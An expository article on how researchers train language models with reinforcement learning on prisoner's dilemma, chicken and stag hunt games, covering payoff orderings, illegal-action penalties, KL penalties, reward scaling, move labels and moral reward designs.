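# Payoff matrices and illegal-action penalties for training language models on social dilemmas

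## The games, the training loop and what counts as an illegal action

In a social dilemma, each person does best in the short run by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if everyone makes it. Game theorists study these dilemmas through small two-player games, the best known of which is the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers now also use these games to train language models. The model plays and receives points for its moves, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring moves more likely.

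The literature consists of a few papers from 2024 to 2026, and much of the evidence comes from three of them. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, rewarded a model for obeying moral norms. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained one model to influence how its opponent learns. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, looked for training methods that produce cooperation without making the model easy to exploit. The models they trained have about two to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and it is an open question how much of what follows applies to large models.

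### Reading a payoff matrix

A payoff matrix is the table that gives each player's reward for every combination of moves in one round. Tennant and colleagues and Garcia Segura and colleagues use the same one for the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the opponent's. The row player receives T (here 4) for defecting against a cooperator, R (3) for mutual cooperation, P (1) for mutual defection and S (0) for cooperating with a defector.

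A best reply is the move that pays most against a given move of the opponent. Against a cooperator, defecting pays 4 and cooperating pays 3. Against a defector, defecting pays 1 and cooperating pays 0. Defection is the best reply both times, so cooperation is strictly dominated, meaning that it does worse than some other action whatever the opponent does. (The better alternative can also be a random mix of actions, which starts to matter once a game has three actions instead of two.)

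A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting, and if only one cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 1 by defecting too. So two self-interested players end up with 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

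The maximin value is the highest expected payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. Cooperating guarantees only 0, while defecting guarantees 1. Mixing the two does not help, because a player who cooperates with probability p expects 1 − p against a defector, which is largest when p is zero. The maximin value of this game is therefore 1, the same as the equilibrium payoff, though the two can differ in other games.

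Three more games recur in the literature.

- **Chicken.** Two drivers head towards each other, and going straight (the counterpart of defecting) beats a driver who swerves (the counterpart of cooperating), but if both go straight they crash, which is the worst outcome for both. Neither move dominates, and there are two equilibria in fixed choices, each with one player swerving and the other going straight.
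- **Stag hunt.** Hunting stag pays best if both players do it and worst for a player who tries it alone, while hunting hare always pays something. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, so the difficulty is one of trust and coordination.
- **Matching pennies.** Each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ, so that one side's gain is always the other's loss. No pair of fixed choices is stable, and in the only equilibrium both players choose at random with equal probability.

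Matching pennies is not a social dilemma at all. Garcia Segura and colleagues include it as a purely adversarial case.

### What repetition adds

Most of the training runs repeat the game, for 20 rounds at a time in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments and 10 in those of Piche and colleagues. In a repeated game, a strategy is a rule for choosing each move based on what has happened so far, so a player can reciprocate, rewarding cooperation and punishing defection. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Grim, a harsher rule, cooperates until the opponent defects once and then always defects. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, used both as fixed opponents for a reasoning model that they observed but did not train.

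Under the matrix above, constant cooperation earns 30 points over ten rounds against tit-for-tat. Constant defection earns 13, with 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. Against an opponent who always defects, constant defection earns 10 and constant cooperation earns nothing. The best strategy in the repeated game therefore depends on the opponent. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models through the Lens of Game Theory* (2025) describes the repeated game as having no clear dominant strategy, although defection dominates in a single round.

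A player who cooperates with tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth earns 31, one point more than by cooperating throughout. If both players know which round is the last, both have reason to defect in it. Cooperating in the round before then can't secure cooperation in the last, so both have reason to defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Patient players can sustain cooperation when they don't know when the game will end, which is why Das and Dube told their model only that the game would probably continue, although every game stopped after thirty rounds. This may matter less for training than the theory suggests, since Piche and colleagues found no empirical difference between training on games of fixed length and games of random length.

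Independent learners each maximise their own reward and treat the other agent as part of the environment. Under ordinary training, they tend to settle on mutual defection even when cooperation is possible. Garcia Segura and colleagues' baseline agents each ended with an average of 1.00 points per round, and Piche and colleagues saw models from several families also drift towards mutual defection.

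### One training step

Tennant and colleagues give the model a prompt containing the payoff matrix as a table and one line of history, for example that last time the model played "action2", the other agent played "action1", and they scored 4 and 0 points. They ask for the action that would achieve the highest possible score, and the model must answer with one of the two labels and no explanation. The labels stand for cooperate and defect, but the prompt uses neither word and does not name the game, so that the model cannot simply repeat what it learned about the prisoner's dilemma in pre-training.

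The model converts this prompt into a probability for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each label is two tokens long, so the model then draws a second. The environment, which is ordinary code, compares the result with the two labels and maps it to a move. The opponent, either a tit-for-tat program or a second model in training, moves at the same time. The environment then looks up the matching cell of the payoff matrix and gives each player its payoff. After five plays against tit-for-tat, or three against another model, the algorithm updates the weights. This cycle repeats 1,000 times.

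The update rests on the advantage, which is how much better an action did than some baseline. In its basic form the rule is

change in weights ∝ advantage × gradient of log π(output | prompt),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the output it produced. Suppose the baseline is 2. A move that earned 4 has an advantage of +2, and the update makes it more likely in that situation. A move that earned 1 has an advantage of −1 and becomes less likely. The reward itself never enters except through this comparison, so a great deal depends on where the baseline comes from.

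PPO (proximal policy optimisation), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), uses a learned value function as its baseline. This second predictor is trained alongside the model and estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation. PPO also limits the size of each update by comparing an output's new probability with its old one and removing the incentive to push their ratio outside a narrow band. With the common setting of 0.2, a well-rewarded token that had a probability of 0.50 brings no further gain in that update once its probability reaches 0.60.

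The value function takes a lot of memory and compute because it is typically another model comparable in size to the one being trained (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that makes this point, introduces GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which doesn't use a value function. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers cooperate and two defect against a cooperating opponent, the rewards are 3, 3, 4 and 4. The average is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so cooperation gets an advantage of −1 and defection +1. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. Because each answer is scored only against the others in its group, GRPO usually needs many more samples per prompt than PPO, as the textbook *Reinforcement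 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question.

Both methods are difficult to apply to repeated games. With GRPO, the prompt includes the history, so different games no longer share a prompt after the first round, and sampling a new group at every point soon takes too much computation. Piche and colleagues instead play a group of complete games from the same random starting conditions and compare each game's return from a given round onwards with the other games' average return from that round.

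The standard PPO implementation in TRL, a widely used library, treats each reply as a complete episode with its own immediate reward. Garcia Segura and colleagues wrote a custom version to avoid this. Tennant and colleagues also used TRL, and their model learned to defect against tit-for-tat, which is a poor strategy over ten rounds by the arithmetic above. A learner that gets credit only for the current round would also defect, so the result may be due as much to the training set-up as to the game.

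Training usually also includes a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving its output distribution away from the original model's. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The penalty is meant to keep the model from losing other abilities, such as writing coherent language, as it is trained to score points. PPO implementations commonly subtract the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. If the original model defected with probability 0.3 and the trained one defects with probability 0.9, the penalty for a sampled defection at a coefficient of 0.2 is 0.2 × ln(0.9/0.3), or about 0.22 points, well below the 1 point that defection gains in the matrix. Piche and colleagues set the coefficient to zero for the prisoner's dilemma.

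### From many thousands of tokens to two moves

Most of the difficulty lies in the step where the environment maps tokens to a move, because the model can output any token in its vocabulary and the game has only two moves. Das and Dube's model, from the Qwen family, has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens. If each move is labelled with a single token, the other 152,062 tokens are not moves. With two-token labels like Tennant and colleagues', a vocabulary of that size allows about 23 billion different answers, of which two are moves.

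An output is a legal action if the environment maps it to one of the game's moves and an illegal action otherwise, so what counts as illegal depends on the mapping. Garcia Segura and colleagues let their model produce exactly one token and accept only the two specified letters. In their prisoner's dilemma, "C" is therefore a move and "Cooperate" is not, even though a human reader would understand it. They describe an illegal action as a failure to produce a reasonable answer rather than a refusal to play, but their environment puts a refusal, the first word of an explanation and a stray punctuation mark in the same category.

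Illegal actions don't arise with the small neural networks that researchers previously used to study these games. Such a network has one output per move and converts the two outputs into probabilities that sum to one, so every sample is a legal move, whatever the weights are. The network may still play badly, particularly because it starts from random weights. A language model starts with an advantage because it can read the rules and has been trained to follow instructions, but it also assigns probability to text other than the two legal moves.

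Instructions prevent most illegal actions, but not all. After training, Garcia Segura and colleagues' agents still chose illegal actions 2% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, 1% in chicken and 0.1% in matching pennies. In about one in six of Tennant and colleagues' early runs, the model never produced a legal token and so never received a payoff from the matrix. They left those runs out of their analysis. A model that begins well can also get worse during training. Under default settings, some of Garcia Segura and colleagues' agents learned to produce a substantial amount of illegal output, and in Piche and colleagues' unstable runs, the model drifted until it often broke the required format and had to try again.

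The designer therefore has to choose the payoffs for the four combinations of legal moves and decide how to handle any output that is not a legal move. One option is to give illegal actions a penalty, written r_null, which in effect adds a third row and column to the payoff matrix. Another is to discard the output and ask again. A third is masking, which sets the probability of illegal actions to zero before sampling. Researchers who use a penalty disagree on its size. For the same prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs from 0 to 4, Garcia Segura and colleagues set r_null at −1 and Tennant and colleagues set it at −6.

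## Choosing the numbers in the payoff matrix

A symmetric game with two moves has only four different payoffs, so its designer chooses four numbers, T, R, P and S. Their order determines which game the players are in, while their sizes determine how much a player gains by defecting and loses from a crash or a betrayal. Two matrices with the same payoff order can therefore still reward quite different play.

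### The orderings that define each game

A matrix is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. These conditions go back to Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah's 1965 book *Prisoner's Dilemma* and Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton's 1981 article *The Evolution of Cooperation*. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube) cites both works for the ordering.

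Because T exceeds R, defecting is the best reply to a cooperator. If R were larger than T, mutual cooperation would be an equilibrium, and the game would be a stag hunt as long as P stayed above S. Because P exceeds S, defecting is also the best reply to a defector. If S were larger than P, the best reply to a defector would be to cooperate, and the game would be chicken. Because R exceeds P, mutual defection leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation. If P were larger than R, both would still defect, but there would be no dilemma.

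The condition 2R > T + S matters only when the game repeats. The payoffs T = 7, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 have the right order but fail this condition. Two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points per round, while steady cooperation earns 3. A researcher who measured cooperation by counting rounds in which both players cooperate would give the alternating pair a score of zero, even though it coordinated best.

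*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (Kölle, Hager and colleagues, 2026) adds a lower bound, T + S > 2P. (Its agents are simulated quantum circuits, but the games are the same.) With both bounds, cooperating raises the pair's combined payoff whatever the other player does, so a player who received the sum of the two payoffs would always cooperate. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of their two players this sum, they found that the equilibrium shifted to that player cooperating and the other defecting.

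Chicken has the ordering T > R > S > P. Garcia Segura and colleagues trace the game to a 1966 article by Rapoport and Chammah. The crash (P) has to be the worst outcome, because if P rises above S, going straight dominates and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If T falls below R, swerving dominates. If S rises above R, both drivers do better when exactly one of them swerves than when both do, and they only have to settle which one.

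A stag hunt needs R > T and P > S, which give it two pure-strategy equilibria, and R > P, which makes the equilibrium where both players hunt stag better for both. If S rises above P, hunting stag becomes the best reply to either choice, which removes the risk that defines the game.

### The matrices in use

The table below lists the main matrices. In the chicken rows, T is the payoff for going straight against a driver who swerves. In the stag hunt row, hunting hare counts as defecting.

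| Game | Used by | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Tennant and colleagues; Garcia Segura and colleagues | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Piche and colleagues; Tirapongprasert and colleagues | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Chicken, severe crash | Garcia Segura and colleagues | 3 | 2 | −5 | 1 |
| Chicken, mild crash | Tennant and colleagues | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | Tennant and colleagues; Garcia Segura and colleagues | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

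Axelrod and Hamilton used the numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0 as their illustration. With these payoffs, defecting gains two points against a cooperator and one against a defector. Changing the 5 to a 4 makes the gain one point in both cases.

Tennant and colleagues trained only on the prisoner's dilemma and kept the other games for testing, along with two coordination games. In Bach or Stravinsky, if both players choose the same concert, one gets 3 and the other gets 2, depending on the concert. If they choose differently, both get nothing. In the game they call defective coordination, mutual defection gives each player 4, mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and a mismatch gives both nothing.

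Garcia Segura and colleagues trained on every game they used, including matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1 and a lopsided prisoner's dilemma in which one player gets 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation. This puts R above T for that player, as in a stag hunt, but the other player still does best by defecting, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium.

*GIFT* (2026) instead varies the payoffs as it trains language models on nine single-round matrix games, including the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt. The environment randomly multiplies each matrix by −1 or leaves it unchanged, then adds an offset of ±100 to every entry. Presumably this stops the model from memorising particular matrices.

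Adding the offset doesn't change the game, but flipping the sign does. Turning 4, 3, 1, 0 into −4, −3, −1, 0 makes cooperating the best reply to both moves, yet two players who both cooperate get −3 each, when mutual defection would have given them −1 each. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but with the two moves' roles swapped. Flipping the sign also turns chicken into a stag hunt and a stag hunt into chicken. *GIFT* aims to teach play that fits the equilibrium, and every flipped matrix still has one, so the method is coherent. But readers can no longer tell from the game's name what the model was playing.

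### Two chicken games with the same ordering

Both chicken matrices in the table satisfy T > R > S > P and have the same two equilibria in fixed choices. Chicken also has a third equilibrium, in which both players choose at random, and this one differs greatly between the two matrices.

Suppose the opponent swerves with probability q. Swerving earns 2 if the opponent swerves and 1 if not, so under either matrix its expected payoff is

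2q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + q.

With the severe crash, going straight earns 3q − 5(1 − q) = 8q − 5. With the mild crash it earns 4q. A player is willing to randomise only if the two moves pay the same, which gives

- severe crash: 1 + q = 8q − 5, so q = 6/7
- mild crash: 1 + q = 4q, so q = 1/3.

In the mixed equilibrium, players facing the severe penalty swerve about 86% of the time and crash in one round out of 49. With the mild penalty, they swerve about 33% of the time and crash in four rounds out of nine. The probability of swerving is q = (S − P) / [(T − R) + (S − P)], which depends on how the loss from a crash (S − P) compares with the gain from beating a driver who swerves (T − R). Going straight risks six points to gain one in the severe game, and one point to gain two in the mild game.

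This probability matters for training even if the models never settle on the mixed equilibrium, because it determines which action is better against a given opponent. Going straight yields a higher payoff than swerving if the opponent swerves more often than q, and a lower one if the opponent swerves less often. Garcia Segura and colleagues' independent learners never settled on the mixed equilibrium, and each run ended in one of the two fixed equilibria.

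Garcia Segura and colleagues measured how often their untrained model swerves, using different pairs of letters as labels for the moves. Averaged over the five possible prompts, the model swerved about 80% of the time with one pair, 50% with another and 26% with a third. All three rates are below 6/7, so swerving is the best reply to any of these opponents in the severe game. In the mild game, going straight is the best reply to the first two. With either of those two label pairs, training two copies of the same model should therefore start off in opposite directions under the two matrices. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, as Tennant and colleagues did not train on the mild game.

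The two games also differ in which outcomes are best for the pair. With the mild crash, the pair gets 4 + 1 = 5 points when one driver goes straight and the other swerves, but only 4 when both swerve. Players who take turns going straight therefore average 2.5 points each, compared with 2 for players who always swerve. With the severe crash, both arrangements give the pair 4 points. Mutual swerving is thus a reasonable measure of successful cooperation in Garcia Segura and colleagues' game, which has the severe crash, but not in Tennant and colleagues'.

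This affects how to read one of Tennant and colleagues' results. They trained a model on the prisoner's dilemma to maximise the combined payoff, then tested it on all five games against an opponent who moved at random. The model did better in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, worse in the coordination games and especially badly in defective coordination. They also report that it cooperated almost all the time in every game.

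Suppose a player always cooperates and the opponent picks each move half the time. The share of the highest possible combined payoff that the pair collects is then

- chicken: 4.5 out of 5, or 90%
- prisoner's dilemma: 5 out of 6, or 83%
- stag hunt: 5.5 out of 8, or 69%
- Bach or Stravinsky: 2.5 out of 5, or 50%
- defective coordination: 1 out of 8, or 12.5%.

The reported results follow this pattern. The differences between games may therefore be weak evidence of how well the moral training transferred, since any player who always cooperates would produce them with these test matrices. With the severe-crash matrix, such a player would have scored 100% in chicken.

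Stag hunts vary in the same way. With the payoffs in the table, if the opponent hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4p and hunting hare has one of 3p + (1 − p). The two are equal at p = 1/2, so a player should hunt stag only if the opponent is more likely than not to do the same. Raising the payoff for a shared stag from 4 to 10 would lower that threshold to 1/8 without changing the order of the payoffs. A designer who wants to know whether a model can learn to coordinate should therefore report how hard the matrix makes coordination.

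### How much patience cooperation needs

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs determine how much a player has to care about the future before cooperation is worthwhile. Let δ be the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one. A δ of 0.9 can mean that the player discounts later points by 10% per round, or that each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another.

Suppose the opponent plays grim, which never forgives a defection. Cooperating in every round earns

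R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

Defecting earns T once and P in every round after that:

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good if R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator is the one-off gain from defecting. The threshold is 1/3 with payoffs of 4, 3, 1, 0 and 1/2 with 5, 3, 1, 0, so raising T by one point means a player has to be noticeably more patient. The threshold is below 1 whenever R > P, so in any prisoner's dilemma a sufficiently patient player will cooperate under this threat. Tirapongprasert and colleagues cite James Friedman's 1971 paper and a 1986 paper by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin for the general result that patience can sustain cooperation.

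Tit-for-tat makes a weaker threat because it forgives. A player can defect, accept one round of punishment while cooperating, and then defect again, earning T, S, T, S and so on. Steady cooperation beats this alternation only if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (R − S),

which is 1/3 for 4, 3, 1, 0 but 2/3 for 5, 3, 1, 0. This is where the condition 2R > T + S comes in again. If it fails, the threshold is 1 or more, and no player who discounts the future at all will prefer steady cooperation with tit-for-tat to alternation.

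Tirapongprasert and colleagues told their model that there was a 70% chance of another round, which is only just high enough for their matrix to favor cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation has an expected value of 10 points, alternating between defection and cooperation 9.8, and constant defection 7.3. They are right to treat cooperation as the best reply, but a player who alternates loses only 0.2 points. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and the same 70% chance, alternating would have been worth only 7.8 points.

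This all assumes that the players don't know which round is the last, because otherwise they can reason backwards from it and defect throughout. Training runs usually have a fixed length, but the model can exploit this only if it can tell which round it is in. Garcia Segura and colleagues never mention in their prompts that the game lasts 20 rounds, and they show their independent learners only the rules and the latest pair of moves. The prompt in round 20 can therefore be identical to the prompt in round 2, in which case the model chooses with the same probabilities. Their shaper, the agent trained to influence its opponent's learning, also gets a running count of past outcomes, so it could in principle work out the round. There is no sign that it relied on this. When they tested the trained pairs in games of 50 and 100 rounds, the shaper's average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma was almost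 the same as in games of 20.

The training algorithm's weighting of later rounds also matters. Piche and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.9, and Garcia Segura and colleagues use 1.0, which means no discounting. Both are well above the thresholds for their matrices. A set-up that credits each move only with its immediate payoff, as the standard PPO implementation in TRL does, has an effective δ of zero. No prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation at that value, because T − R is always positive.

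Clearing the threshold is not enough to produce cooperation, because the formula assumes that the opponent already punishes defection. Independent learners tend to defect even with a high discount factor. If neither model has learned to punish, defecting still earns each of them more reward.

### Multiplying the payoffs or adding a constant

Suppose the designer multiplies every payoff by a positive number a and then adds a constant b. In a game of n rounds, a strategy that used to earn a total of X now earns aX + nb. If one strategy earned more than another before, it still does, so every best reply and every equilibrium stays the same. The thresholds above don't change either. They are ratios of payoff differences, so b cancels in the subtraction and a cancels in the division.

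This holds only if the game's length is fixed. If an illegal output ended the game, for example, adding 100 points to every round would make staying in the game matter far more than which moves the model chose, and subtracting 100 would make it best to produce an illegal output immediately. The designer also has to apply the same transformation to r_null, or the size of the penalty will change relative to the other payoffs.

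Training can still change when the equilibria don't, and the clearest reason is the KL penalty. Consider a single decision with a KL coefficient β. The policy that maximises expected reward minus the penalty gives each action a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(reward / β).

The odds of defecting rather than cooperating are therefore the original odds multiplied by exp(gain from defecting / β). With the matrix 4, 3, 1, 0, the gain is always 1. If the original model defects 30% of the time and β is 0.2, the odds rise by a factor of e⁵ (about 148), and the ideal policy defects 98% of the time. Dividing all payoffs by five doesn't change the game, but if β stays at 0.2, the factor falls to e (about 2.7) and the ideal policy defects only 54% of the time.

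Adding a constant to every payoff has no such effect, since it multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. It can still disturb training through the baseline. If every payoff is 100 points higher than PPO's value function predicts, every move the model tries looks like a success and becomes more likely. GRPO avoids this problem because subtracting the group's average removes the constant at once.

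Piche and colleagues divide the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma by five, which turns 5, 3, 1, 0 into 1, 0.6, 0.2, 0. They use no KL penalty in this game, but they give the model a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, with a coefficient of 0.01, so the scale still matters because it sets how much the payoffs count relative to that bonus. In their two negotiation games, they divide the payoffs by 100 and use a KL coefficient of 0.001.

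Garcia Segura and colleagues start with a KL coefficient of 0.2 and let the software adjust it towards a target amount of drift, which should offset part of the effect of payoff scale. They also divide the rewards by their standard deviation. This reward scaling makes the overall size of the payoffs irrelevant, but a single extreme payoff can then shrink all the other differences. If the four outcomes of chicken were equally common, driving straight instead of swerving against a driver who swerves would gain a player 0.32 standard deviations in the severe-crash game and 1.35 in the mild one. The raw gain is twice as large in the mild game, and much of the remaining difference comes from the −5 payoff for a severe crash.

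Of these groups, only Tennant and colleagues report trying different payoff ranges, 0 to 4 and 0 to 100. They also varied the KL coefficient, the reward normalisation and r_null, and kept the combination that trained most stably, which had payoffs from 0 to 4. They don't report how each setting did on its own, so their choice is weak evidence that small payoffs are better. With reward normalisation, the two ranges would give legal moves the same advantages as long as the model produced no illegal outputs. Any difference would then have to come from illegal outputs or from the prompt, which states the payoffs.

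## What the model is shown and what it is paid

Training uses the numbers in a payoff matrix in two ways. The designer writes them into the prompt, and the environment uses them to calculate the reward, which drives the changes to the model's weights. A designer can show the model one matrix and reward it according to another, or reword the prompt without changing the rewards. How the model plays at the start of training depends largely on the prompt, and the reward then determines the direction in which training changes that play.

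### Names for the moves

Piche and colleagues call the moves "A" and "B", and Tennant and colleagues call them "action1" and "action2", because a model that recognises the prisoner's dilemma may fall back on what it learned in pre-training. Neither prompt names the game. Garcia Segura and colleagues also leave out the name, but they label the moves in the prisoner's dilemma "C" and "D", the usual abbreviations for cooperate and defect, and those in chicken "S" for swerve and "G" for go straight.

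The familiar labels "C" and "D" may not matter much. The untrained model cooperated at a high rate with them, but it also cooperated about 75% of the time with "H" and "K", which aren't associated with cooperating or defecting. Whatever the labels, a model could recognise the game from its payoffs, particularly the values 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are common in the literature.

How often the model makes a legal move does depend heavily on the labels it is asked to write. Tennant and colleagues and Garcia Segura and colleagues both train the two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, so their prompts can be compared. Tennant and colleagues tried to test whether telling the untrained model to be moral would work as well as training it, but they couldn't because the untrained model was largely unable to answer their prompt with a legal label. It did better when the prompt described two flatmates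 deciding whether to clean, without any numbers. With single letters as labels and one particular wording, Garcia Segura and colleagues' untrained players made the same legal move in about 99% of opening rounds.

Tennant and colleagues found that "action1" and "action2" gave the most stable training and the most consistent behaviour across runs. They also tried A and B, X and Y, 0 and 1, XY and YX, and random strings of two, three and seven tokens. They don't report separate results for these alternatives, so it is hard to say how much worse they were.

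### How labels set the starting policy

An untrained model can give very different probabilities to two action labels that have the same effect in the environment. Garcia Segura and colleagues used this to create opponents that started out with different tendencies to cooperate. For all 325 pairs of capital letters, they calculated how likely the model was to choose each move in the opening round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. They then picked the pairs with which the model came closest to cooperating 75%, 50% and 25% of the time.

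The table gives the resulting probabilities of cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, assuming the first move in each previous outcome is the model's own.

| Labels for cooperate and defect | Opening round | After both cooperated | After it cooperated and the opponent defected | After it defected and the opponent cooperated | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, K | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
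| N, Y | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| I, X | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

At the start of training, the rows average 0.75, 0.66 and 0.33, so the last two pairs are more cooperative than their targets. The pattern within each row is also odd. With "N" and "Y", the model cooperates 38% of the time after mutual cooperation and 87% of the time after the opponent has taken advantage of it, and it is difficult to see a strategy in this.

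Whether the starting point matters depends on what the researcher measures. Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper earned between 3.95 and 3.99 points per round against each of these three opponents, close to the maximum of 4. Their main finding therefore holds when the labels change.

One control experiment tested whether the shaper's running count of past outcomes was enough to explain its success. Two independent learners were trained on the game of chicken, and only one of them was shown the count for the current game. That player averaged 2.60 points and the other 1.38, and four of the five runs ended in the equilibrium that favoured the informed player. In the ordinary baseline, where neither player saw the count, both averaged 2.00 over ten runs.

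This result may not show a benefit from information, because the informed player started out ahead. In 40% of the opening rounds, it went straight while the other player swerved. Both players used the same model and labels, so the extra text in one prompt had presumably shifted that player's first moves. Garcia Segura and colleagues then changed the other player's labels from "S" and "G" to "N" and "M", keeping the payoffs and the information the same. The informed player then swerved while the other went straight in 46% of opening rounds, and every run ended with 1.00 for the informed player and 3.00 for its opponent.

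The severe crash in this game probably explains why the players' starting behavior matters so much. Going straight is better only against an opponent who swerves more than 86% of the time. If both players start below that level, both have reason to swerve more. The one who already swerves more often passes 86% first, and the other's best reply is then to go straight. After that, one player's swerving and the other's going straight reinforce each other. Five runs per condition is a small sample, but the complete reversal is strong evidence that labels can determine which equilibrium the players reach in chicken.

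The order of the moves in the prompt has a similar effect. When Garcia Segura and colleagues listed the two moves in reverse, both players cooperated (or swerved, in chicken) in almost every opening round. Some runs stayed that way, because a model that never tries defecting gets no evidence about the reward for it. The researchers added a temporary bonus for varied choices, calculated over only the two legal labels because a bonus across the whole vocabulary would have encouraged illegal actions. Even with the bonus, both players kept swerving in one chicken run.

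Piche and colleagues also noticed that behaviour can be sensitive to the output format they asked for, and they settled on one that worked well enough. Using a single format is reasonable for showing that a training method can work, but riskier for learning which outcome a matrix tends to produce, since a different pair of letters might have led to a different outcome.

### Larger and smaller numbers in the prompt

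Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the best replies unchanged, but a model that reads the payoffs without being trained on them may still respond to their size. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, tested this on three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. They multiplied the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma (10, 6, 2 and 0) by 0.1, 1 or 10. The models played ten-round games in English or Vietnamese and saw the full history. The moves were neutrally named "Option A" and "Option B", but each player was given a cooperative or selfish personality. Each setting covered 40 games and 400 decisions.

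Huynh and colleagues conclude that defection was most frequent with the smallest numbers, but their results varied by model. GPT-4o became more selfish as the numbers shrank, Mistral Large became more selfish as they grew, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed only a weak and inconsistent relationship.

It is also unclear how the models interpreted the numbers. Huynh and colleagues introduce the matrix as a table of payoffs, with the ordering of a standard prisoner's dilemma, but they analyse the results as penalties that players should keep low. The matrix is a prisoner's dilemma under both readings, but the two moves swap roles. Option A is defection if the numbers are penalties, which is how they count it, and cooperation if the numbers are gains. A model that misread the numbers as gains would therefore be counted as defecting when it was trying to cooperate, and vice versa. Huynh and colleagues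 suspect that Claude 3.5 Haiku misread the smallest numbers in Vietnamese and tried to maximise its penalties.

The study is decent evidence that the size of the numbers can change how an untrained model plays, but weak evidence about the direction of the change. Rescaling the payoffs in the prompt may therefore change the policy that training starts from, even if the designer rescales the rewards so that every learning step stays the same. A designer who wants smaller rewards for technical reasons can divide them in the code without changing the prompt.

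### Paying the game's payoffs or something else

If the model's training reward is exactly the payoff shown in the matrix, researchers can compare the outcome with game theory. If two models end up defecting, the incentives explain it. This approach also fits the question Piche and colleagues ask about what happens when separate developers each train an agent to pursue its own objective. The agents can reach a bad outcome even if nobody intends one.

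To change the outcome, Tennant and colleagues replace or adjust the payoff for most of their models with an intrinsic reward that expresses a moral value. They argue that this makes the value explicit, whereas training on human preferences leaves it implicit in thousands of comparisons between answers. They acknowledge the drawback that someone has to define the reward for each environment.

They use three moral rewards. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. The deontological reward ignores payoffs and charges the model 3 points for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round. The combined reward is the model's own payoff minus that charge. Each one produces a different matrix for the model, shown below for legal moves only. (Illegal actions get −6 throughout.)

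| Reward | Opponent's previous move | Both cooperate | Model cooperates, opponent defects | Model defects, opponent cooperates | Both defect | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game payoff | Either | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Defect |
| Utilitarian | Either | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Cooperate |
| Deontological | Cooperated | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 | Cooperate |
| Deontological | Defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Either |
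| Combined | Cooperated | 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 | Cooperate |
| Combined | Defected | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Defect |

Under the utilitarian reward, cooperating earns 2 points more than defecting whatever the opponent does, so defection is strictly dominated. The combined reward has no single matrix because it depends on the opponent's previous move. If the opponent cooperated in the previous round, the penalty for defecting turns a 1-point gain into a 2-point loss. If the opponent defected, the penalty doesn't apply and the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The best reply in any single round is therefore to copy the opponent's previous move, which is tit-for-tat.

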